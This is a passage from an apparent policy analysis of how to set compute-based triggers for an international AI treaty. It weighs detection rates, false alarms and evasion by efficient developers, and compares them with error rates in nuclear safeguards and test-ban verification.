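In this formula, f is the bell curve of declared compute and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. Evaluated numerically, the formula gives 7.07%, which is the share of declared runs that are violations and get flagged. Of 10,000 declared runs, 786 would be violations and 9,214 would be compliant. The trigger would catch 707 of the violations (90%) and miss 79. It would also flag 2,905 of the compliant runs (32%) as false alarms, so 20% of its 3,612 flags would be correct.

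The same steps for the other quantiles give this table:

| Quantile | Efficiency assumed | Trigger (FLOP) | Violations caught | Compliant runs flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50th | 1 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 18% | 0.9% | 64% |
| 80th | 2.6 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 58% | 8% | 37% |
| 95th | 6.6 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 90% | 32% | 20% |
| 99th | 15 | 6.9 × 10^24 | 99% | 60% | 12% |

The assumption in the top row is right on average but catches fewer than one violation in five, because a central trigger catches only runs of at least 10^26 FLOP, and just 2.3% of declared runs are that large. Most violations in the example come from developers with above-average efficiency and runs of a few times 10^25 FLOP, which fall below the trigger.

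### The trade-off curve

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of violations caught (vertical axis) against the share of compliant runs flagged (horizontal axis), with one point for each possible trigger. The curve runs from the bottom left, where the trigger is so high that it flags nothing, to the top right, where it flags everything. Flagging runs at random, regardless of compute, would give points on the straight diagonal between those corners. An inspector who knew every developer's efficiency would be at the top left, catching all violations with no false alarms.

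The curve rises steeply and then flattens. Between the 50th and 80th percentiles, each extra percentage point of compliant runs flagged comes with about five more percentage points of violations caught. That gain falls to 1.4 points between the 80th and 95th percentiles, and to 0.3 between the 95th and 99th. Catching the last few violations means flagging many more compliant runs, because these violations are smaller runs by very efficient developers, in a range of compute where there are many harmless runs. Whether catching them justifies the extra false alarms depends on how much harm each kind of error does, which the curve doesn't show.

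Only a smaller spread bends the whole curve towards the top left. If s were 0.25, the 95th-percentile trigger would rise to 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP. It would catch 93% of violations and flag 9% of compliant runs, compared with 90% and 32% in the example.

### Why most flags are wrong

At the 95th percentile, the trigger catches nine in ten violations, but four in five flags are false alarms. Compliant runs outnumber violations by nearly twelve to one, so flagging a third of the compliant runs produces far more flags than catching nine in ten violations.

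A flag still raises the chance that a run is a violation from 7.9% to 20%, and the absence of a flag lowers it to 1.2%. The odds that a flagged run is a violation are the odds before the flag multiplied by the ratio of the share of violations flagged to the share of compliant runs flagged. At the 95th percentile, this ratio is 90 ÷ 32, or just under 3. If both rates stayed the same, fewer than 3% of flags would be right if violations were 1% of declared runs, and 55% would be right if violations were 30%.

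If an agreement deters most violations, a larger share of its flags will therefore be false alarms than if nobody respected it. A low share of confirmed flags could mean that the trigger is badly set or that the parties are complying.

Nor is the base rate a fixed fact about the world, because developers decide whether to violate partly in response to enforcement. Game theorists have modelled this since the 1960s, originally for arms control, as a contest between an inspector and someone with a reason to break the rules. Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang (2013), in *Inspection and crime prevention*, review this work. In the basic model the inspected party violates with a probability of

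p = c / (λ × (l + f))

where c is the cost of an inspection, λ the chance that an inspection catches a violation, l the violator's gain and f the fine. If an inspection becomes half as likely to succeed, violations become twice as common. The formula shouldn't be used to predict a treaty's base rate, because the inspector in the model collects the fine and loses whatever the violator gains, and a treaty inspectorate does neither. But it does suggest that a weaker trigger would invite more violations as well as missing more of them, an effect that the table leaves out.

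Flags also differ in strength, which the averages in the table hide. In the example, the chance that a run is a violation depends only on how large it is:

- 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP: 5%
- 2 × 10^25 FLOP: 8%
- 5 × 10^25 FLOP: 27%
- 10^26 FLOP: 50%
- 2 × 10^26 FLOP: 73%

An inspectorate that treated every flag alike would ignore how far each training run exceeded the trigger. It could instead inspect the largest runs first, and a government reading a list of flags should ask how far above the trigger each one is.

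### False alarms in a year

A rate of 32% per run adds up over a year, even if a negotiator might find it tolerable for a single run. Suppose the parties declare ten compliant runs a year, and the runs' efficiencies vary independently.

| Quantile | Expected false alarms a year | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 50th | 0.09 | 9% |
| 80th | 0.8 | 59% |
| 95th | 3.2 | 98% |
| 99th | 6.0 | over 99.9% |

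The parties should expect a false alarm about every four months with a 95th-percentile trigger, but less than once every ten years on average with a central trigger.

The chances in the last column fall only modestly if the errors are shared. In the extreme case, where all ten developers have one common efficiency that the inspector doesn't know, the chance of at least one false alarm falls from 9% to 8% at the 50th percentile, from 59% to 50% at the 80th and from 98% to 91% at the 95th. Much of the risk comes from differences in the runs' sizes, which a common efficiency doesn't change.

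Ten runs a year is probably low. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that developers will release about 15 models a year within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date, with a 90% interval of 6 to 35. With 15 compliant runs, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to 13% at the 50th percentile and 73% at the 80th. At the 95th, the expected number of false alarms is nearly five a year.

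Yearly counts are also harder to manipulate than rates. If the treaty required developers to declare small runs too, and they declared ninety tiny ones alongside the original ten, the share of compliant runs flagged at the 95th percentile would fall from 32% to about 3%, but the number of false alarms would stay the same. A party that wants to defend a low trigger can quote the smaller percentage, so readers can't interpret a rate without knowing which runs it covers.

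### How many real models are this large

Epoch AI lists 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates were trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, and names another 22 that it thinks probably used less but can't rule out. Only two models on the list have estimates above 10^26 FLOP: xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10^26, which Epoch marks as speculative). The newest entries date from mid-2025, so the list is certainly incomplete by now. A separate Epoch AI summary gives Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

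Epoch gives compute figures for 25 of the 33. The example's central trigger would flag two of these. The 80th-percentile trigger would flag eight, although two of the eight, GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, are at 3.8 × 10^25, within rounding distance of the trigger. The 95th-percentile trigger would flag 19, and the 99th would flag all 25. The list spans more than two years of releases, and the capability line in the example is invented, so these counts don't imply that any of the models would be a violation. But they do show that many well-known models fall in this range of compute, since moving from the central estimate to the 95th percentile divides the trigger by less than seven and flags nearly ten times as many of them.

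Forecasts for the present are much higher than the mid-2025 list. Kumar and Manning expected 77 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026 (90% interval 51 to 119) and 24 above 10^26 (12 to 38). Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with scenarios from 10 to 80. The two forecasts agree fairly well, but both extrapolate from Epoch's database of notable models, so they would share any bias in it. Kumar and Manning report that their intervals contain all the historical counts from 2020 to 2023, but this is weak support because they fitted the model to data from the same years.

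The forecasts for 10^26 may be too high. They assume that the largest runs keep growing, but GPT-5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, which Epoch lists at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Transformer calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP to continue the trend of earlier GPT generations, each of which used about a hundred times as much compute as the last.

The number of models trained with more than 10^26 operations already matters in law. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that the California act, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than that amount. A treaty would probably produce a different count from any of these, since Epoch counts a base model and its later versions once. For example, its projections treat DeepSeek-V3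 and the reasoning model built on it as a single entry. A treaty that required a fresh declaration for each round of further training would cover more runs, but it would also discourage some of the largest.

### If the assumptions are wrong

The table depends most on s. If s is really 1, the correct 95th-percentile trigger is about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a sixth of the figure in the table. That trigger would catch 98% of violations but also flag 88% of compliant runs.

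A spread of 1 is worse if the inspector doesn't know about it. The inspector would keep the trigger at 1.5 × 10^25, believing it was at the 95th percentile when it was at the 79th. The trigger would catch 62% of violations instead of 90%, and nothing in the declarations would reveal the mistake.

Epoch's estimates of training compute provide one check on the spread. Many developers don't publish their compute, so Epoch fills some of the gaps in its list by estimating compute from benchmark scores, using other models whose compute is known. This is the inspector's problem in reverse, because Epoch starts from capability and assumes an efficiency to infer compute. When Epoch tested the method on models with known compute, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For example, DeepSeek-V2's scores implied 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, but the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24, so the model was 4.6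 times as efficient as the method assumed. If the errors follow a bell curve on a log scale, an average error of 2.2× corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.43 orders of magnitude.

That is encouragingly close to 0.5, but the test included only a handful of models, and Epoch limited it to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. Epoch also didn't apply the method to reasoning models, because their scores may relate differently to training compute. A treaty written now would mostly cover reasoning models, so its inspectors should expect a spread wider than 0.43.

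The bell curve may understate how common very high efficiencies are. Some published intervals for the field's yearly efficiency gain, such as the one around 3×, extend much further above the central estimate than below it, even on a logarithmic scale. A single breakthrough could also put one developer far ahead of the rest.

We can see how much this matters by replacing the bell curve with a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard curve with fatter tails. We scale it so that the middle half of developers falls in the same range as before.

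| Quantile | Trigger with a bell curve (FLOP) | Trigger with fat tails (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 50th | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| 80th | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^25 |
| 95th | 1.5 × 10^25 | 9.2 × 10^24 |
| 99th | 6.9 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^24 |

The two curves agree almost exactly at the 80th percentile but differ by a factor of seven at the 99th. If the other curve is right, a run at the bell curve's trigger of 6.9 × 10^24 has an almost 4% chance of being a violation, rather than the intended 1%. Data on ordinary developers can't settle which curve is right, because the curves are nearly the same for those developers. A negotiator who asks for a 99% guarantee is therefore relying on the part of the estimate with the least evidence.

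The assumption about the size of declared runs is also weakly supported. Kumar and Manning decided against fitting any standard curve to past training compute because it was unclear which, if any, would fit. Epoch describes the distribution as heavy-tailed, with a few models at the frontier and many far below it. The trigger formula stays the same because it doesn't involve the distribution of declared compute, but the error rates change. If runs in the example centred on 3.2 × 10^25 instead of 10^25, the 95th-percentile trigger would catch 98% of violations and flag two-thirds of compliant runs. About 32% of flags would be correct, up from 20%, because violations would now be 24% of all runs.

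Efficiency and compute might also be correlated. If developers with better methods tend to have more chips, with a correlation of 0.5, the base rate rises from 7.9% to 12.4%. If developers who are short of chips work harder on their methods, with a correlation of −0.5, it falls to 2.3%. Both are plausible, so an inspectorate should treat any single figure for the share of correct flags as rough, even if its estimate of the spread is good.

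### A developer that knows its own efficiency

The table treats developers as if they chose their compute without thinking about the trigger. A real developer would read the treaty.

A developer with an efficiency of 8 needs 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP to reach the capability line, which is below the 95th-percentile trigger of 1.5 × 10^25. It can honestly declare a run of 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, build a model with an effective compute of 1.1 × 10^26 and receive no flag. A developer with an efficiency of 5 can't do this, because it would need 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Any developer whose efficiency is above the quantile the inspector assumed can violate the treaty without being flagged. The share of developers able to do so is therefore 1 − q, which is 50% at the 50th percentile, 20% at the 80th, 5% at the 95th and 1% at the 99th.

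The average detection rate doesn't apply to developers that know the trigger and stay below it. A trigger that catches 90% of violations in the table would catch none of theirs, because the 90% are all developers that went over it. The 1 − q rule also doesn't depend on the base rate or the typical size of declared runs, so it is more reliable than any figure in the table, provided the estimate of the spread is right.

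Game theory gives the same result more generally. Kolokoltsov and colleagues describe a model by Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir in which the inspector sets an acceptable probability of false alarm, the violator then chooses the violation that is hardest to detect, and the inspector picks the test that performs best against it. When declared compute is the only evidence, that violation is a run just under the trigger, which the trigger never detects. One remedy from the same literature is to inspect at random, so that a run below the trigger still carries some risk, but inspectors would then need evidence other than the declared total.

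Heim and Koessler argue that compute is hard to circumvent, since a developer that uses less of it will generally end up with a less capable model. They treat efficiency gains as gradual progress across the field, distinct from evasion. Their argument holds for a developer with a given method, and it explains why most developers can't cross the capability line while staying below the compute trigger. The informed violator can do so without circumventing anything, because it already has a better method than the inspector assumed and only has to stop training before it reaches the trigger. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) make the more general point in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that even robust proof that a developer stayed below some number of operations doesn't show that the number addresses the policy concern behind it.

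A developer probably doesn't know its own efficiency exactly, since efficiency varies so much between models from the same company. But it can run small experiments beforehand and test the model during training, and an inspector who sees only the declared total can do neither. If the developer overestimates its efficiency, it ends up with a legal model, isn't flagged, and can try again. If efficiency varied independently from run to run, five attempts just below a 95th-percentile trigger would give an average developer a 23% chance of exceeding the capability limit at least once.

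Compliant developers may also change their plans to stay below the trigger. One with an efficiency of 1 that had planned a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP might halve it to avoid a flag, although it could legally have used almost 10^26. If many did so, there would be fewer false alarms than the table gives, but the low trigger would have discouraged legal training. Declared runs would also cluster just below the trigger, where informed violators would be hard to tell from compliant developers avoiding a flag.

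The number of developers matters more here than any average. If ten developers have independent efficiencies, the chance that at least one could cross the capability line without being flagged is 89% with the trigger set for the 80th percentile of efficiency, 40% for the 95th and 10% for the 99th. A lower trigger also limits how far past the line a developer can go, because its unflagged effective compute can't exceed the trigger multiplied by its efficiency. A developer with an efficiency of 15 could reach 15 times the capability line under the central trigger, and a little more than twice the line under the 95th-percentile trigger.

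## Choosing the quantile by the cost of each error

To set a trigger, the parties have to decide how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one missed violation. Any quantile they choose for the trigger implies such a number, even if nobody states it.

### The cost ratio behind a quantile

Let M be the harm from a missed violation and F the harm from a false alarm. If a run has a probability p of being a violation, leaving it alone costs p × M on average, and flagging it costs (1 − p) × F. Flagging is worthwhile when

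p × M > (1 − p) × F

A run exactly at the trigger for quantile q has a probability of 1 − q of being a violation. If the trigger is in the best place, the two sides are equal for that run, since larger runs are worth flagging and smaller ones aren't. Substituting 1 − q for p gives

M / F = q / (1 − q)

The 50th percentile therefore suits parties who think a miss is as bad as a false alarm. The 80th percentile is best if they think a miss is 4 times as bad, the 95th if 19 times and the 99th if 99 times. In general, if a miss is R times as bad as a false alarm, the best quantile is R / (1 + R). If a miss is ten times as bad, the best quantile is 10/11, or about the 91st percentile, which puts the trigger in the running example at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

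The base rate affects the total losses but doesn't appear in this formula, because the inspector already knows how large the run is and needs only the chance that its developer is efficient enough to cross the line. The table gives the total losses for the running example, per 100 declared runs, with each false alarm counting as 1.

| How many times as bad a miss is | No trigger | 50th | 80th | 95th | 99th |
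|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 7 | 11 | 30 | 55 |
| 5 | 39 | 33 | 24 | 33 | 56 |
| 10 | 79 | 65 | 41 | 37 | 56 |
| 20 | 157 | 129 | 74 | 45 | 57 |
| 100 | 786 | 643 | 338 | 108 | 66 |

For example, the 95th-percentile trigger misses 0.8 violations and raises 29 false alarms per 100 runs. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the total loss is equivalent to 10 × 0.8 + 29 = 37 false alarms. The best quantile for that ratio, the 91st percentile, would reduce the loss only to 34, so an error of a few percentile points matters little.

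Greatly underestimating how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm does more harm than greatly overestimating it. If a miss is 100 times as bad, parties who choose the 80th percentile lose 338 units, compared with 66 at the 99th. If a miss is only 5 times as bad, those who choose the 99th lose 56 instead of 24. Parties who can't decide between two very different ratios therefore have some reason to lean towards the higher quantile.

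M should include only the harm that a flag would prevent. If investigators stop only half of the violations they look into, M is halved, so a ratio of 10 becomes 5 and the best quantile falls to the 83rd percentile. F depends on what happens to a flagged developer. A routine inspection might take up a few days of its time, while a long suspension could make it lose a lead over its competitors. The parties can't settle the ratio until they know what a flag will lead to.

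The implied ratio also depends on the spread in efficiency. The 95th-percentile trigger in the running example implies that a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm with the assumed spread of 0.5, but only about 4 times as bad if the spread is 1. A government that thought the spread was 1 might call the trigger reckless even if it agreed with the drafters about the harm from each error.

### Three decision rules

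Minimising expected cost is one way to choose a threshold. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026), a paper on acting on AI predictions, also lists rules that first fix an acceptable detection rate. Minimising expected cost requires a figure for each harm and a trustworthy probability for each run. It also assumes that developers don't adjust their runs in response to the threshold.

The Neyman–Pearson rule lets the parties choose a trigger without quantifying the harm of a missed violation. They set a ceiling on the share of compliant runs they may flag, then catch as many violations as they can within it. When declared compute is the only evidence, the ceiling determines the trigger. In the running example, a 5% ceiling puts the trigger at 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP, the 73rd percentile, and catches 46% of violations. A 1% ceiling puts it at the 51st percentile, almost exactly the central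 estimate, and catches 20%.

A ceiling on the false alarm rate suits a system that presumes innocence, because it protects compliant developers however harmful a violation might be. It still implies a judgment about how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. A 5% ceiling treats a miss as 2.7 times as bad, and a 1% ceiling treats the two as about equally bad. A party that thinks a miss is twenty times as bad shouldn't accept either ceiling just because 5% and 1% are familiar numbers. Even at a 5% false alarm rate, ten compliant runs a year would have a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm, assuming independent errors.

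Parties who worry more about misses can set a target detection rate instead. Catching 90% of violations requires the 95th-percentile trigger, which flags 32% of compliant runs. No trigger in the example catches 90% of violations while flagging 5% or less of compliant runs. The spread would have to fall from 0.5 to about 0.2 to allow this, with about two-thirds of developers within a factor of 1.6 of the median.

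The third rule is to choose the option whose worst case is least bad. If a developer could have any efficiency at all, ignoring a run could at worst miss a violation, and flagging it could at worst raise a false alarm. As long as the miss is worse, this rule flags every run, including a student's. Anyone who uses the rule to set a usable trigger has therefore ruled out some efficiencies as too unlikely.

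Game theorists combine the second and third rules. In the model by Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, the inspector prepares for the violation that is hardest to detect at a given false-alarm rate. They and Kolokoltsov and colleagues also describe how to calculate the best rate from what each side stands to gain or lose. The calculated rate replaces the conventional ceiling on false alarms, but it requires estimates of those gains and losses, which the ceiling was supposed to make unnecessary.

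### The quantile inside a worst case

If efficiency has no upper limit, no trigger above zero is completely safe. A run just below a trigger T crosses a capability line L if the developer's efficiency is greater than L / T. This ratio is finite however small T is, and a bell curve on a logarithmic scale gives some probability to efficiencies above it. Lowering the trigger only reduces that probability.

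The shape of the tail determines how quickly the probability falls. The table compares the bell curve in the running example with the fat-tailed curve that matches it for the middle half of developers.

| Trigger (FLOP) | Efficiency needed to cross the line unflagged | Chance with a bell curve | Chance with fat tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 10 | 2.3% | 5.4% |
| 10^24 | 100 | 0.003% | 1% |
| 10^23 | 1,000 | one in a billion | 0.3% |

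Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, cite an American limit of one in a billion per flight-hour on failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely. Parties who wanted a one-in-a-billion chance of a violation from a training run at the trigger would set the trigger at 10^23 FLOP if they trusted the bell curve. If the other curve were right, the chance would be more than three million times what they intended. Koessler and colleagues consider estimates of AI risk too unreliable to settle decisions by themselves, and advise using them mainly to help choose capability limits.

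Efficiency probably has a limit, since a developer can't train a capable model with no computation, but nobody knows where it is. A negotiator who says that no developer could be more than 15 times as efficient as the reference method is therefore judging that anything above 15 is too unlikely to plan for. On the example's estimate, 15 is the 99th percentile, so choosing it implies that a missed violation is about 100 times as bad as a false alarm. If the spread were 1 instead, 15 would be only the 88th percentile, and the ratio would be about 7. Drafters who describe an assumption as the worst case should therefore also state its quantile and the spread used to calculate it.

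Doctors face a similar choice when they screen for disease. *Uncertainty-Aware Last-Layer Adaptation of RETFound for Referable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (2026) tested AI models for detecting diabetic eye disease. With a low enough threshold, a model caught every case that needed referral in one set, but it also raised 928 false alarms and correctly cleared only about 10% of the cases that didn't need referral. That threshold still wasn't guaranteed to catch every such case in the next set of patients.

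### Arguments for a high quantile

People can usually correct a false alarm, since a developer who loses two months to an investigation can resume training. They may not be able to correct a miss, because nobody can recall a model after thousands of people have copied it. Scher and colleagues defend their low compute limits on similar grounds. They consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable, and point out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. They admit that their agreement would mean giving up useful AI, imposing costs on industry and financial markets, and risking leaks of sensitive information through verification, but they think racing towards superintelligence would be worse.

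Irreversible harm is a good reason to make M large, but it doesn't determine how large. An infinite M would put the trigger at zero. A usable figure has to account for the chance that a missed model never does damage, and for the harm that would happen even if the model were flagged.

The capability line may already include a safety margin. Suppose models become dangerous at 3 × 10^26 effective FLOP and cautious drafters set the line at 10^26. A run at the 95th-percentile trigger has a 5% chance of crossing the line but less than a 0.5% chance of being dangerous. The parties would think they were treating a miss as 19 times as bad as a false alarm, but for dangerous models the ratio would be more than 200. They may want that much protection, but they should account for the margin when they choose the quantile.

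Informed violators are another reason for a high quantile, a strong one if developers are determined to cheat but a fairly weak one if most intend to comply. Suppose 100 developers each plan one run, and ten of them would violate if they could avoid a flag. Moving from the 95th to the 99th percentile reduces the share of developers able to avoid one from 5% to 1%, which prevents 0.4 violations on average but flags about 25 more runs by the other ninety. That is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 60 times as bad as a false alarm. If fifty of the developers wanted to violate, the break-even ratio would be about 7.

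### Arguments for a more central one

High quantiles depend on the tail of the efficiency estimate, where the evidence is weakest. A negotiator could reasonably object to flagging most compliant runs based on a guess about that tail.

A trigger set at the central estimate would leave half of developers able to cross the line unflagged. Poor evidence about the most efficient developers is no reason to ignore them, so it is better to choose a higher quantile that the data can still support. At the 90th percentile, the bell curve and the fat-tailed curve give triggers of 2.3 × 10^25 and 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, a difference of only about 20%. The triggers differ by a factor of 1.7 at the 95th percentile and by a factor of seven at the 99th. Parties who want more protection than the 90th percentile gives would do better to seek more evidence about the developers than to move further into the tail.

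A low trigger also burdens lawful research. In the running example, moving from the 95th to the 80th percentile avoids about 21 false alarms per 100 declared runs but misses 2.5 more violations. The change is worthwhile if a miss is less than about 8.5 times as bad as a false alarm. Defenders of the 95th percentile can reply that F is small, and the ratio high, if a flag leads only to a short, confidential inspection. This reply fails if the flagged developer must stop work for months, or if rivals treat every flag as an accusation.

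The trigger also works only on countries that consent to the treaty, and a state whose companies keep getting flagged for harmless runs may leave. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their proposal doesn't yet exist. Missed violations can also drive countries away. Scher and colleagues expect every party to want assurance that the others have no secret projects, and a trigger that half of developers can evade provides very little assurance.

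These arguments are strongest against the two ends of the range. The 50th percentile makes sense only for parties who think a forbidden model is no worse than a mistaken flag, and few such parties would bother to negotiate a treaty. The 99th requires more precise knowledge of rare efficiencies than anyone has. Between them, the choice depends on values as much as on data. Koessler and colleagues similarly argue that setting an acceptable level of risk involves weighing harms against benefits and deciding how much the cost of precautions should matter and how to treat uncertainty about each of these.

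### Why the parties would choose differently

Governments could agree on how bad each error is and still want different quantiles, because each would mainly count false alarms against its own developers and violations missed in other countries. Suppose each government thinks a missed violation is ten times as bad as a false alarm, and developers everywhere are equally efficient. Suppose also that the leading country declares 80% of all runs and a follower declares the other 20%.

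Each country multiplies the ratio of 10 by the share of runs that are foreign and divides by the share that are its own. The leader gets 10 × 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 2.5, so its best quantile is the 71st percentile. The follower gets 10 × 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 40, so its best quantile is about the 98th percentile. The leader would therefore want a trigger of 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP and the follower about 1.0 × 10^25, even if both are honest about how dangerous they think AI is.

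The follower can also object to a common trigger, because its developers are less efficient. Suppose the two countries have equal numbers of developers, with a median efficiency of 2 in the leading country and 0.5 in the other. If the spread within each country is 0.4, the spread across all developers is still 0.5, so the common trigger stays at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. A run of that size has about a 10% chance of being a violation if it comes from the leader, but only 0.25% if it comes from the follower. Using this trigger for both countries means treating a miss as about 9 times as bad as a false alarm for the leader and about 400 times as bad for the follower.

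Separate triggers at each country's own 95th percentile would remove this unfairness. The leader's would be 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and the follower's 4.4 × 10^25. However, the follower would then benefit from appearing less efficient than it is, and the leader would have to trust an estimate of that efficiency. The leader might also refuse a treaty that let its rival use four times as much compute before being flagged.

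The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material into weapons, already tailors its work to each state by considering six factors. Its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) lists them, including the state's technical capabilities, its cooperation with inspectors and the agency's past experience there. The IAEA describes the factors as factual and objective, and it doesn't judge a state's intentions when it analyses how the state could acquire weapons material. *Summary of the 16th Applied Antineutrino Physics Workshop 2023* (2024) describes a method for using the same factors to decide how likely a reactor monitor must be to detect a diversion. A compute treaty could also tailor its checks to each country, but a country's number of reactors is much easier to establish than its developers' efficiency.

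An inspectorate would have different interests from either country. A missed violation that later became public could destroy its reputation, which would push it towards a high quantile, but too many flags would overwhelm its staff, which would push it towards a lower one. If countries declared eleven runs a year and the inspectorate could investigate only two, it would want a trigger of about 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the 86th percentile, whatever the harms were. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* treats thresholds matched to capacity as a separate policy from those based on error rates. A limited budget is a legitimate constraint, but the parties would then be setting the cost ratio by deciding how many inspectors to hire.

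In domestic regulation, Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate people to decide how much risk is acceptable. A treaty has no regulator above its parties, so they have to negotiate the ratio themselves. They should do so before anyone is flagged, because afterwards each government will know whether changing the quantile would clear its own developer.

### Error rates in nuclear safeguards

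IAEA inspectors start from the hypothesis that no nuclear material is missing, and they reject it only if a shortfall is larger than measurement error can readily explain. A more cautious inspector requires a larger shortfall before raising an alarm, which can protect the inspected state from a false accusation. In compute inspections, caution has the opposite effect, because a cautious inspector assumes that a developer is unusually efficient and so raises the alarm sooner.

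The 2001 edition of the IAEA's glossary put the usual false-alarm probability at 5% or less. The 2022 edition says it is generally small and gives 1% as an example. The glossary has no legal force. The stated purpose of keeping the probability low is to limit how many discrepancies and false anomalies inspectors must investigate, and neither figure is a judgement about the relative harm of false alarms and missed violations.

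The IAEA now lists detection probabilities of 20%, 50% and 90% for low, medium and high verification levels, and uses them to decide how many items to check. The actual probability of detecting a diversion may be lower, because a measurement can fail to identify a defective item. Researchers often adopt a stricter pair of targets. *A Neutrino Detector Design for Safeguarding Small Modular Reactors* (2023), for example, aims for at most 5% false alarms and 10% missed detections. The 10% miss rate corresponds to the IAEA's high level, which its inspectors do not meet everywhere.

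A strict ceiling on false alarms makes small diversions hard to detect. The IAEA counts 8 kg of plutonium as a significant quantity, roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make a bomb. Suppose the measurement error at a plant has a standard deviation of 8 kg. With a 5% ceiling, inspectors would raise an alarm only when more than about 13 kg appeared to be missing, so they would detect the loss of 8 kg only 26% of the time. A 1% ceiling would reduce that to 9%.

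A proposal for monitoring nuclear reactors has the same limit. *Detection of Anomalous Reactor Activity Using Antineutrino Count Rate Evolution* (2010) proposed counting antineutrinos, particles that pass through a reactor's shielding. With a 5% false alarm rate, the test could detect the loss of 73 kg of plutonium over 90 days with 95% probability. The IAEA's goal was to detect a loss of 8 kg over the same period. If the signal shrinks in proportion to the loss and the measurement errors follow a bell curve, the test would detect an 8 kg loss only about 10% of the time. The paper proposed the test as an addition to existing safeguards and predicted that better detectors would improve it.

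An inspected country may also be able to exploit the ceiling on false alarms. *Cerium ruthenium low-energy antineutrino measurements for safeguarding military naval reactors* (Cogswell and Huber, 2021) examines how inspectors could check that a submarine in port still has its nuclear reactor. Antineutrinos from the shut-down reactor would reveal its presence, but their number would also reveal how hard it had run at sea, which navies keep secret. The design therefore lets the owner vary the distance between detector and reactor without telling the inspectors. Inspectors have to keep false alarms at 5% even if an honest owner has chosen the distances that make its reactor hardest to detect, which makes it easier for a dishonest owner to hide a missing reactor. In one calculation with two submarines side by side, the worst arrangement reduced the chance of detecting a missing reactor to 4%.

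Cogswell and Huber say that a miss has far worse consequences than a false alarm, but that the consequences of both are hard to quantify. They kept the 5% ceiling on false alarms and looked for a detector that would still catch 90% of diversions against the owner's best arrangement. Detectors of one to two tonnes were enough for submarines moored side by side, compared with about 100 kg for a lone submarine. A compute inspector who sees only the declared total has no equivalent of a larger detector.

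The IAEA is cautious in the other direction when it decides what to look for. Its estimates of how quickly a state could turn diverted material into weapon components assume that the necessary facilities already exist and that the state has tested the processes. It defines a "significant quantity" of nuclear material as an amount from which it can't rule out that a bomb could be made. The agency therefore assumes a capable adversary when it sets its goals, while still guarding against false accusations when it tests the evidence. A compute treaty could likewise set a low capability line and a strict limit on false alarms, but with a spread of 0.5 in efficiency, most violations would still go undetected under that limit.

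AI verification research already uses the 5% convention. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests whether electrical measurements can show that chips are doing undeclared training. It sets its alarm at the 95th percentile of scores recorded during declared work, so about 5% of honest activity should set it off. This limits false alarms against honest operators, whereas using the 95th percentile of efficiency in a compute trigger limits missed violations. The alarm could be set this way because the recorded work was known to be honest. An inspector who sees only declared compute has no runs known to be honest, and would have to estimate the false-alarm rate from the same uncertain efficiencies used to set the trigger.

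## How measurement error led to accusations under nuclear test limits

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests by the United States and the Soviet Union to a yield of 150 kilotons, where a kiloton is roughly the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT. Neither country ratified it until 1990, but both said from 1976 that they were keeping to the limit. Unlike nuclear safeguards inspectors, who can measure the material they are checking, each country had to judge the other's compliance from a distance. American analysts had no access to the Soviet test sites, so they estimated yields from seismic waves recorded thousands of kilometres away. In the 1980s the US government accused the Soviet Union of probable violations. The accusation depended on how analysts converted seismic waves into kilotons, and for years their conversion made Soviet tests look much larger than they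 were.

### From seismic waves to kilotons

Analysts relied mainly on P waves, compression waves that travel deep through the Earth and are detectable at great distances even from small explosions. A seismic station measures the size of the wave, corrects it for distance and takes the logarithm. The average over many stations is the explosion's magnitude, written mb. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a report by a research agency of the US Congress, gives the general form of the next step:

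magnitude = A + B × log(yield) + bias correction

Analysts find A and B from explosions whose yields they know. The Americans knew the yields of only their own tests and a few French ones, so they fitted the relation to the Nevada Test Site.

The rock deep under Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of a P wave's energy. The main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, sits on old, cold rock that transmits P waves well. The same bomb would produce a larger magnitude in Kazakhstan than in Nevada, so an analyst who used the Nevada relation between magnitude and yield without a correction would overestimate the yield of every Soviet test. This was a systematic error, as is a wrong assumption about yearly efficiency gains, which shifts the estimate for every AI developer.

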